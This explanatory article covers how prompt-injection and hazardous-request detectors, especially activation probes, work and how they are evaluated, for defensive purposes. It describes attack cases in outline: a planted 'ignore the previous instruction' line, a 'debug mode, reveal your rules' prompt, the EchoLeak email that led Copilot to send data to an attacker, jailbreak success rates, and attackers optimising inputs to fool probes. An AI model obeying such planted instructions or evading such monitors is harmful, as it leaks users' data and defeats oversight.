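# Internal methods for detecting prompt injection and dangerous-knowledge use in language models

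## Prompt injection, hazardous requests and the two kinds of detector

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes from the text so far how likely each possible next fragment is, adds one, and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and so do agents, in which the model also calls tools, for example to search a mailbox, open a web page or send a payment. The model receives the result of each call as more text.

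Operators of language models face two kinds of misuse that are easy to confuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in material that the model will read while working for someone else. In a hazardous request, the user asks for help that would materially assist a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber attack. Developers train their models to resist both, but the results are imperfect, so operators add detectors. Some detectors read the model's input and output text. Others read the numbers that the model computes in between. These internal detectors take little compute to run, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, already uses them in its products. It is harder to say how well they work and exactly what they detect.

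### One sequence for instructions and data

Most applications built on a language model start from a fixed instruction that the developer wrote. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summarising bot whose prompt asks for a concise summary of the passage that follows. The application appends the passage to the prompt and sends both to the model. If the passage ends with a sentence telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and output "Injected", the model may well do so. The attacker can do this without breaking into the system, by writing a sentence where the application expects data.

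Before the model runs, software splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. Applications usually mark where the developer's text ends and the user's text or a web page begins, often with special tokens. But these markers are also tokens, and the model processes them with the same mechanisms as the rest of the text.

Practically all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which at first represents only that token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer takes it as input and adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state.

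Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from elsewhere in the text. For the current token, each head computes a weight for every token up to and including the current one, then copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. A small network then processes each token separately. If the vector *h* enters the layer, the heads contribute *a* and the small network contributes *m*, then the vector that leaves is *h* + *a* + *m*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

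Nothing in this design gives the developer's sentence more authority than the attacker's. An attention head at the final token can attend to either sentence, and the same learned parameters process both. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, describe language models as having no hard architectural boundary between instructions and data. Developers train models to rank the system message above text from a tool, but this ranking is learned behavior, and models sometimes fail to follow it.

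In SQL injection, an older security problem, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form and a careless program runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which settle in advance which part of the message is a command, so that the database can never run the rest. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with a language model, which has no categories of "data" and "instruction" and only predicts the next token. The NCSC concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of this kind. That conclusion is about guarantees, and how far training and detection can lower the success rate of attacks is a separate, empirical question.

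An injected sentence can change the model's answer only through these shared vectors and heads, so it should leave some trace there for an internal detector to look for, possibly before the model has produced a word. That does not mean a detector can tell this trace from those left by harmless text.

### Instructions from a third party

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the chat box. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* gives a typical example, a message telling the model that it is now in debug mode and should reveal its hidden rules. In indirect injection, the instruction is in external content that the model processes during normal operation, such as a web page or an email. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) attribute the vulnerability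 to the practice of combining developer instructions and third-party data in the same natural-language text.

Direct injection makes sense only where the user and the developer want different things, as with a customer-service bot that holds confidential rules. Ordinary chat has no application to subvert, and Jacob and colleagues point out that users are unlikely to attack themselves. Indirect injection, in which a third party attacks the user, is more serious for agents, and most work on internal detection concerns it. Gupta and Tembey use a fairly standard threat model, in which the attacker controls the external text but not the user's task, the system message, the model's weights or the detector.

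The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. According to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began with an email to an employee on an ordinary subject such as staff onboarding. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about onboarding, Copilot searched for relevant material, found the attacker's email, and followed its instructions to gather sensitive information and send it to the attacker's server.

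Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found the flaw and told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished its patch in May, and the researchers published on 11 June (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*). The attack was a demonstration, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). The email got past Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and several other protections, which Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe one by one in *EchoLeak*. This shows that an injection can get through a commercial product's full set of defences and reach private data, but a single success by professionals against a single filter is little evidence of how often filters fail.

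*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) lists two more demonstrations of prompt injection. A message in a public GitHub issue led a coding agent to publish data from its user's private repositories, and a message in a public Slack channel led Slack's assistant to leak the content of private channels.

Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as an instruction in a tool output for the agent to do something other than what its user requested. A line asking people to bring a laptop to Thursday's workshop is also an instruction, but it is harmless because it is addressed to human readers. A detector that reacts to anything phrased as a command will flag every such line, and mailboxes are full of them.

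Some researchers define prompt injection much more broadly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés for text that applicants had hidden from human readers, and found it in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these hidden passages contained no explicit instruction and were mostly lists of skills meant to improve the applicant's score. These lists are manipulative, but a detector that looks for planted instructions would miss them. The rest of the discussion uses the narrower sense, in which an injection contains an instruction.

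Even then, an injection can be present without having any effect. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with real injections from the web on 13 models. Compliance, meaning that the model acted on the planted instruction, peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. A detector of presence and a detector of compliance would therefore correctly give different results on most of these pages.

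### Requests from the user

With hazardous requests, the adversary is the user, who asks the model for help directly. No third party hides instructions in a document. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example of where the company draws the line for Claude. Claude may help with college chemistry homework, but not with synthesising a Schedule 1 chemical (the most tightly restricted class under the Chemical Weapons Convention).

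Developers train models to refuse hazardous requests. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging a request so that the model answers anyway. In Anthropic's tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with no additional safeguards, which is a reason to add them. The most worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works for many different questions, because someone planning an attack would need answers to more than one.

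People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and Jacob and colleagues criticize some detectors for also conflating the two, which can cause extra false alarms. A jailbreak is meant to defeat the model's safety training, while an injection is meant to defeat the application's purpose, and the injected request may be entirely harmless in other contexts. "Forward the March invoice to this address" is a reasonable request from a user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email. An injection detector therefore has to track where text came from and what the user wanted, while a detector of hazardous requests mostly has to judge content, whoever wrote it.

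Adversaries also differ in how much feedback they get. A user sees a refusal and can rephrase and try again, while someone who plants text in a web page may never learn how any model responded to it.

A hazardous request is also distinct from harmful assistance, which is the part of the model's answer or actions that actually helps with something dangerous. The model may refuse the request, or give a reply too vague or inaccurate to be useful. Prompt injection can also lead to harmful assistance, as when a planted instruction tells an agent to attack a computer system, and the output is then harmful even though the user is innocent.

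### Reading the text or reading the model

A black-box filter works only from text. Small filters are classifiers such as Prompt Guard, which Meta trained on a large collection of attacks. The version that Shire and Kim tested in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models it protects. Large filters are themselves language models. Zhang and colleagues describe PromptArmor, which asks a reasoning model whether an input contains an injection, and DataSentinel, which uses a model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to be more sensitive to injected instructions.

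Some filters check what the agent does instead of the suspicious text. AlignmentCheck, another Meta tool, has a language model compare the user's request with the agent's actions and judge whether the latest action serves a purpose that did not come from the user. For hazardous requests, Anthropic's first classifiers judged the user's input and the model's output separately, and their successor judges the two together.

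Black-box filters work with any model, including one that a company rents over the internet and can reach only by sending and receiving text. The drawback is that a second program has to process everything again. This is quick for a small classifier, but Kale and Vishwanath put the time at around a second per item for a detector that is itself a large language model.

An internal detector reads activations that the model already computes to produce its answer. Anthropic notes that a model normally uses these activations once and then discards them, so reading them adds almost no computation. The most common kind of detector is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Others measure which parts of the text particular attention heads attend to. Some detectors can flag a problem before the model writes anything, in time to block the answer or the tool call.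 Those that need the model's response can only interrupt it or report on it afterwards.

Internal detectors require access to the model's activations. Organisations that run open-weight models on their own machines have this access, as do developers running their own closed models. Customers who use a closed model through a text interface do not, so they can buy or build a filter but must rely on the supplier for any internal detector. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products, so customers of at least one large supplier benefit indirectly. A new model also generally needs a new probe, because activations in one model do not correspond to those in another.

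Anthropic also makes the stronger claim that internal detectors are harder to fool, because an attacker can shape text more easily than activations. That may be true when attackers don't know about the probe, but Kale and Vishwanath cite work in which attackers who knew about it optimised their inputs until the hidden states looked harmless.

### From scores to alarms

Nearly every detector, internal or not, produces a score and flags cases that score above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both and never lowers either.

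To evaluate a detector without choosing a threshold, researchers usually use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

None of these figures takes account of how rare attacks are. Suppose an agent service handles 1,000,000 tool outputs, of which 1 in 1,000 contains an attack, and the detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. That sounds good. There are 1,000 attacks, and the detector catches 950. There are also 999,000 harmless outputs, and it flags 1% of them, which is 9,990. Of the 10,940 alarms, about 9% are real. The general formula for this share, the precision, is

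precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

where *π* is the share of items that are attacks, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. When *π* is small, *F* dominates the result.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is a realistic rate depends very much on the material. In the résumés Zhang and colleagues studied, the rate was about 1 in 100, including hidden keywords. On the open web, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about 8 per million. They searched for known phrases and checked the matches by hand, so they would have missed injections in unfamiliar wording, and the true rate is probably higher. The same hypothetical detector gives very different results across this range.

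| Share of items that are attacks | True alarms per million items | False alarms per million items | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 8 in 1,000,000 | about 8 | about 10,000 | under 0.1% |

If 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, the false-positive rate would have to fall to just under 0.1%, a tenth of what it was, for even half the alarms to be real. Jacob and colleagues therefore measure recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, Prompt Guard caught 9.4% of the attacks in their own benchmark, and the detector they had trained caught 65.3%.

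AUROC is a poor measure of performance at low false-alarm rates because it averages over all thresholds, including the many that no operator would use. For example, two hypothetical detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.95. The first scores 90% of attacks above every harmless item and scatters the other 10% randomly among the harmless items (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95), so an operator can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms. The second scores every attack above 95% of harmless items but below the other 5%, so it catches nothing until the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of harmless traffic. If 1 item in 1,000 is an attack, that means 49,950 false alarms for every 1,000 attacks caught.

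Real detectors have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that read records of an agent's tool calls. One had an AUROC of 0.879. At an attack rate of 2%, and with a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. The choice of harmless examples mattered as much as the rarity of attacks. Precision was 0.117 when the harmless examples were all ordinary sessions, and 0.039 when they were all hard negatives, which closely resemble attacks. These detectors do not read activations, but the same arithmetic applies to probes.

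Published evaluations rarely show this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven, in which attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. No evaluation varied its own share.

Even a detector with a near-perfect AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when injections are rare. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a text classifier to an AUROC of about 0.998. If 10 in every 100 inputs were injections, 89% of its alarms would be real. That share would fall to 43% at 1 in 100 and to 7% at 1 in 1,000, slightly worse than the hypothetical detector above.

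A detection threshold that works on one kind of text may not work on another. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) reports a test on a mixture of injection benchmarks in which both versions of Prompt Guard, at their default thresholds, missed more than 90% of attacks. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, recall ranged from 0.9% to 12.5% across all the methods tested. The mixture was artificial, with attacks making up 88% of it, so these numbers don't predict how any particular product will perform, but they are a reason to distrust default thresholds on unfamiliar traffic.

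The harm done by 9,990 false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If it blocks the tool output, the agent loses 9,990 harmless emails and web pages. If it only sends the item to a slower second check (a cascade), and each check takes a second, then checking all 10,940 alarms takes about three hours of computing per million tool outputs, which many operators could afford. Refusing a user's question does more harm. Anthropic listed a 0.38% rise in refusals of harmless queries among the drawbacks of its first classifiers for hazardous requests.

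## How a probe turns activations into an alarm

To build a probe, researchers run the language model on examples with and without the thing they want to detect, and save some of the activations. They then fit a small classifier on these activations to separate the two groups, and use further examples to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. This process doesn't change the language model.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had about 3,200 examples, mostly short attack requests labelled by cybersecurity experts and harmless prompts from ordinary use. The team ran the model on each prompt and saved every token's activation at one layer, halfway through the model.

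### Fitting the weights

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant called the bias. For an activation *x* it computes the score

*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *w* · *x* means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the products. The logistic function turns the score into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of +2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12.

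Each training example has a label *y*, which is 1 if the example is harmful and 0 if it is not. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the probability misses the label:

loss = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the probe had weights (1.5, −0.5, 0) and a bias of −1. The activation (2, 1, 7) would score 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82 that the example is harmful. The loss is 0.20 if it is harmful and 1.70 if it is harmless. The third number, 7, makes no difference because its weight is zero.

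Logistic regression finds the weights and bias with the lowest average loss over the training examples, usually in small steps. For a single example, the loss changes with the weights at the rate (*p* − *y*)*x*, so each step moves the weights towards the activations of harmful examples that scored too low and away from those of harmless examples that scored too high. Examples that the probe already classifies correctly and confidently have *p* close to *y*, so they barely change the weights.

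An activation may contain several thousand numbers, and a probe with that many weights can separate a few thousand training examples perfectly by chance. Good results on the training data therefore mean little. Developers penalize large weights to reduce this overfitting, and they test the probe on examples it was not trained on. Kramár and colleagues saw little or no overfitting in their probes, even after 1,000 passes through the data.

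The model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain information that the text lacks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proves this formally. But the model rearranges the information, so a property that is hard to compute from the words may show up in a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. A good fit means that some direction in the activations separates the two sets of examples, but it doesn't show what else differs between them.

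For a slightly more complicated probe, Kramár and colleagues passed each activation through a small neural network, with two layers of 100 units, before computing scores. This lets the probe use combinations of features; for example, one number might matter only when another is large. The trained probe also depends more on its random starting weights, so they trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data.

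### Setting the threshold

Developers choose the threshold on held-out examples, because a threshold of zero is sensible only if real traffic has the same mix as the training set and both kinds of error matter equally. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. They had earlier given missed attacks a weight of 1. With the change to 5, the design they eventually selected missed 8.58% of short attacks instead of 16.71%, but raised false alarms on 0.7% of short ordinary prompts instead of 0.21%.

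In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared detectors by the attacks they missed at a fixed false-positive rate. They set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

A low target like this requires a lot of harmless held-out data. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless examples. The true false-positive rate will exceed a target *α* only if all *m* examples miss the top *α* of the distribution, which has probability (1 − *α*)^*m*. Gao uses this to calculate that 95% confidence in a 5% false-positive rate requires at least 59 harmless examples. By the same formula, a 0.1% rate requires 2,995. Both figures assume that future traffic resembles the held-out examples, an assumption that is often weak.

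A probe can have a high AUROC and still fail as an alarm. In one of Gao's tests, a probe had to predict whether an agent that had just read an injected instruction would carry it out. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction. Thresholds set for 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases.

Gao let the agent try each task ten times and counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt raised one. If a detector has a false-positive rate of *p* per check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a rate of 5% per check becomes about 40% over ten checks. Operators therefore have to set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate for whatever an alarm interrupts, which may be a whole task.

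### Choosing layers and tokens

In the first layers, an activation mostly represents its own token, because the attention heads have brought in little context. In the last layers, it increasingly serves to predict the next token. Researchers often choose a middle layer as a compromise, as Kramár and colleagues did, but this is only a rule of thumb.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided choosing a layer by joining the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people Anthropic had asked to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, meaning the model gave a harmful answer that the probe never flagged. Every probe that used fewer layers did worse.

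More layers also mean more data. At two bytes per number, an activation of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes. For a million-token prompt, the activations from one layer take about 8 gigabytes, and those from 46 layers take about 377. Kramár and colleagues saved the activations from their single layer to disk, which made it quick to try new designs. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to run the model again during training than to move activations in and out of storage.

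Developers can also choose what to read within a layer. Most probes read the residual stream. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compared this with reading only what the attention heads add (*a*) or only what the small network adds (*m*), in three open-weight models. It scored the probes with a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. The residual stream was never the best choice. For chemical weapons, *m* beat it by 12, 6.6 and 10.9 percentage points. For biology, *a* was best in two models and *m* in the third, with leads of 1.5 to 3.6 points.

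The choice of token also matters. Many probes read only the activation at the last token, because attention heads draw only on the current and earlier tokens, so no other activation can reflect the whole text. This works well for a single decision before the model answers. It is less suitable for finding one bad line in a long document, because the last token's activation may contain little information about that line.

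A probe trained at one position may also fail at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares two ways of using a direction fitted at the last token: scoring only the last token, or scoring every token and keeping the highest score. Keeping the highest score gave a lower AUROC in every case. These probes had no training at the other positions, so the result doesn't rule out scoring every token.

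### Many tokens, one verdict

A probe that scores every token gives 1,000 scores for a 1,000-token text, but the operator needs one verdict. Combining the scores into one is called pooling.

**Mean pooling** averages the probe's token scores. For a linear probe, this equals the score of the average activation, so training is simple and takes little compute. Mean pooling also keeps a score for each token, which researchers can display as a heat map over the text, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

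Averaging token scores dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text. Suppose a text contains ten consecutive harmful tokens that score +6 each, and every other token scores −2. In a 20-token text, the mean is (10 × 6 − 10 × 2) / 20 = +2. In a 1,000-token text, it is (10 × 6 − 990 × 2) / 1,000 = −1.92, close to the −2 of a text with no harmful tokens. With a threshold of zero, the probe misses the attack once the text is 40 tokens long.

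**Attention pooling** uses a weighted average with learned weights. The probe has a second vector *q* and gives a token with activation *x* a weight proportional to exp(*q* · *x*). It can also use several such vectors, called heads, in parallel and add up their results. Attention pooling helps, but less so as the text gets longer. Suppose each harmful token gets 20 times the weight of a harmless one. The pooled score in the 20-token text rises to about +5.6. In the 1,000-token text, the ten harmful tokens have a combined weight of 200 against 990 for the harmless tokens, and the score is about −0.65. In a million-token text, the score is close to −2 again.

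**An exponential moving average** gives more weight to recent tokens. After token *j*, which scores *s*ⱼ, the running value is

*E*ⱼ = *α**s*ⱼ + (1 − *α*)*E*ⱼ₋₁

and the final score is the highest value that *E* reaches anywhere in the text. Kramár and colleagues took this method from earlier work at Anthropic, with *α* = 0.5. In the example, *E* is at about −2 when the harmful passage starts. The first harmful token lifts it to +2, the second to +4, and the tenth to 5.99, however long the text is.

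In **MultiMax**, each head scores every token and keeps only the highest score instead of averaging. The probe then adds up the heads' highest scores. With one head, the example scores +6 at any length.

**The maximum of rolling means** averages the scores within a short window, slides the window along the text, and keeps the highest average. With a ten-token window, the harmful passage exactly fills one window, so the final score is +6. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced this for probes, and Kramár and colleagues combined it with attention weights inside each window.

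The last three methods all find the passage. They differ in how they treat a harmless text in which one stray token happens to score +6:

| Pooling method | Ten harmful tokens in 20 | Ten harmful tokens in 1,000 | One stray token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +2.00 | −1.92 | −1.99 |
| Attention, with 20 times the weight on high-scoring tokens | +5.6 | −0.65 | −1.84 |
| Exponential moving average, *α* = 0.5 | +5.99 | +5.99 | +2.00 |
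| MultiMax, one head | +6.00 | +6.00 | +6.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means, ten tokens, equal weights | +6.00 | +6.00 | −1.20 |

Only the rolling mean separates the passage from the stray token at a threshold of zero. Attention weights inside the window weaken this separation because they let the stray token outweigh its neighbours. If the token had the same 20-fold weight, its window would score about +3.5.

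### Long prompts on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on very long prompts. They combined harmful requests with code from public repositories, placing the request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. They built harmless long prompts in a similar way from ordinary coding questions. These harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Except where the table notes otherwise, they trained the probes only on short prompts.

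| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of rolling means with attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

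On short attacks, the first three probes missed 13.69%, 9.98% and 8.58%, so they would have seemed fairly similar to someone who tested only on short prompts. At full length, the mean probe missed nearly everything and the selected probe missed about 3%, as the arithmetic predicts. The exact figures are less certain than the two decimal places suggest. Most published percentages for long attacks fit a test set of 231 prompts, in which case 3.03% is seven misses.

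The false alarms in the right-hand column occur because the probe uses the maximum token score, and each additional token in a longer text is another chance for a stray high score. If one harmless token in a million crossed the threshold, independently of the others, about 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts would raise an alarm. Kramár and colleagues had also set the thresholds on short prompts, which have far fewer tokens that could trigger a false alarm. Raising the threshold for long prompts would remove some of these false alarms but would also miss more attacks.

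Training on long prompts also solved the problem, as the last row shows. But the activations no longer fit in the memory of Google's chips, and training cost 22 times as much. The selected probe did almost as well without training on long prompts.

An automated search reached a similar design. Kramár and colleagues gave an attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. The best probe from about 2,500 attempts used both the highest and the lowest value across the text. It missed 4.76% of long attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.72%. This evidence is weaker because the search's feedback included some long prompts.

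On twelve ordinary classification tasks with a different model, however, attention probes did as well as any other method tested. The training and test texts in those tasks came from the same source. Rolling windows have an advantage when real prompts are much longer than the training examples, but they don't help much with other differences between the two. For example, the selected probe still missed 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation.

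### Judging text while the model writes it

Kramár and colleagues classified prompts, which are complete when the probe reads them. A probe that monitors an answer has to classify it after each token, before the rest has been generated. Most of the pooling methods above can do this efficiently. Attention pooling, for example, only has to store a running weighted average and the total weight so far, and it can discard each activation after updating them.

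Training is harder because the labels usually cover a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless opening, but one then turns to weapons and is labeled 1, while the other stays harmless and is labeled 0. A probe trained to predict the label at every token gets contradictory targets for the opening. If it outputs a probability *p* there, its average loss is −½ log *p* − ½ log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.5. The probe would therefore learn to give the harmless opening a score of 0.5.

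The method of Cunningham and colleagues has two parts. The first is to smooth the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

*u*ₜ = (*s*ₜ + *s*ₜ₋₁ + … + *s*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging the scores over a 16-token window limits the effect of a single high-scoring token, so the probe needs consistent evidence over several tokens. After training, an exponential moving average replaced the window, which requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

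The second part is a softmax-weighted loss. They computed the cross-entropy loss at each position as usual, but gave position *t* the weight

*g*ₜ = exp(*u*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(*u*ₖ/*τ*)

and added up the weighted losses. The sum in the denominator runs over all positions, so the weights add up to 1. The constant *τ*, called the temperature, controls how unequal they are. At a very high temperature all positions count equally, and near zero only the highest-scoring one counts. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

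Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 opening positions that score −4 and 20 later positions that score +4, as they should. Because the whole exchange is labeled 1, each opening position counts as a serious mistake, with a loss of 4.02, and an ordinary average gives a loss of 3.35. With softmax weights, the 100 opening positions together get less than 0.2% of the weight and the loss falls to about 0.025, so the probe can score the opening as harmless while adding little to the loss.

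In a harmless exchange, the same weights make the loss stricter. If 119 positions score −4 and one scores +4, the ordinary average loss is about 0.05, too small to affect training much. With softmax weights, the +4 position gets 96% of the weight and the loss is 3.86. This suits a monitor that interrupts the answer at the first alarm, because one false alarm is enough to interrupt a harmless answer, however well the probe scored the other positions.

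The softmax probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* looks similar, but it uses the weights to average the token scores and computes a single loss from that average. Cunningham and colleagues compute a loss at every position and weight the losses, so their probe learns to give a usable score throughout the text.

They tested each part on the 7,000 exchanges described above. Attacks succeeded most often against the probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weights. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. The combination also beat a loss based on the highest score so far, which trains the probe on only one position at a time and can be hard to optimise. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, while much shorter or much longer ones did worse. Because these were recorded attacks cut off at 20,000 tokens, the results do not show how the method handles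 prompts as long as those Kramár and colleagues used, or attackers who adapt to the probe.

The softmax weights concentrate training on the positions that already score highest, which in a conversation about biology may just be the technical terms. He et al., two of whom also wrote *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that this made probes raise false alarms on harmless expert questions, even though the training data contained plenty of harmless science. They replaced the softmax weights with the average of the eight highest-scoring windows and added a penalty for uneven scores. They applied the penalty only to harmless exchanges, because the evidence in harmful ones may really be scattered.

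He and colleagues report 35.55% better recall than strong earlier probes of this kind at a 1% false-positive rate. The gains on chemical weapons were smaller. With Llama 3.1, their low-false-positive version of AUROC rose from 78.93% to 80.96% with the eight windows and to 81.68% with the penalty as well, while repeated training runs of the new probes varied by two to three points. Windows that start one token apart share 15 of their 16 tokens, so a single short burst can raise all eight, and the method requires less independent evidence than it seems to. He and colleagues also found that it still struggled with long professional conversations full of technical terms.

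A probe can also replace the fixed pooling rule with a small recurrent network, which updates a stored state at each token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses such a network in its Iris Cyber Probe.

### The cost per token

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 layers × 4,096 numbers per activation).

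A separate language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe. The 27-billion-parameter model itself needs about 54 billion, so the probe increases its operations by less than 0.001%.

More elaborate probes still need little arithmetic. A network like the one Kramár and colleagues used, with two layers of 100 units, would need around 840,000 operations per token to process one activation of 4,096 numbers. The estimates count only arithmetic, not the time it takes to move activations to wherever the probe runs or any delay while the system waits for a score before releasing the next token.

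## Detecting that an injected instruction is present

To train a probe for prompt injection, developers first have to decide which texts contain an injection. This is easy for crude attacks but harder for ordinary email, because much of it tells somebody to do something.

### Presence and exposure

Injection presence means only that the input contains an injected instruction. Gupta and Tembey stress that the model need not recognise or follow the instruction. Presence is therefore a property of the text, and someone who knew where the text came from could label it without running the model.

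Exposure is a narrower idea for agents, which may read many tool results during one task. An agent is exposed when the tool result it has just read contains an injected instruction. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, apply this label at every point where the agent is about to respond or act. Suppose a user asks an agent to go through the morning's email and add any meetings to the calendar, and the second email contains an injection:

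| What the agent has just read | Injection anywhere in the context | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | No | No |
| First email, harmless | No | No |
| Second email, with an injection | Yes | Yes |
| The calendar, harmless | Yes | No |

In the last row, the injection can still influence the agent because the second email is still in the text the model processes. The exposure label marks the point just after that email arrives, when an operator can remove the email before the agent acts.

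*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) defines an "exposure state" slightly differently, as the agent's context at the first step that includes the injected tool output. This is the earliest point at which a monitor could notice the injection. The two definitions agree in this example. If the agent later opened another poisoned email, Dong and colleagues would count a second exposure, but the exposure state would still be the one from the first email.

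The label a probe is trained to predict affects how well it works. Dong and colleagues trained one set of probes on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to predict exposure, and another set to predict whether an injection had appeared anywhere so far. On new kinds of attack and task, the exposure probes had AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976, and the others had AUROCs of 0.874 to 0.932. Both sets read the activation at the end of the context, which may retain less about a tool result from several steps ago.

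### Instructions that are not injections

Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as an instruction that is intended for the agent and asks for something other than what the user requested. A text can look like an attack without meeting all three conditions.

The email asking people to bring a laptop to Thursday's workshop is addressed to human readers, so an agent that reads it is not exposed to an injection. The content gives a clue, since software can't carry a laptop. If the email also asks people to confirm by replying, that clue disappears, because an agent with access to the mailbox could reply. Under the definition, the email still isn't an injection, because it is addressed to people. If the agent replied without being asked, that would be the agent's mistake and not the result of an attack.

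A news article about prompt injection may quote an attack word for word. The journalist is showing the instruction to readers, not giving it to an agent, so by the same definition the article contains no injection. A filter that searches for known phrases would still flag it, and a model might even obey the quoted instruction.

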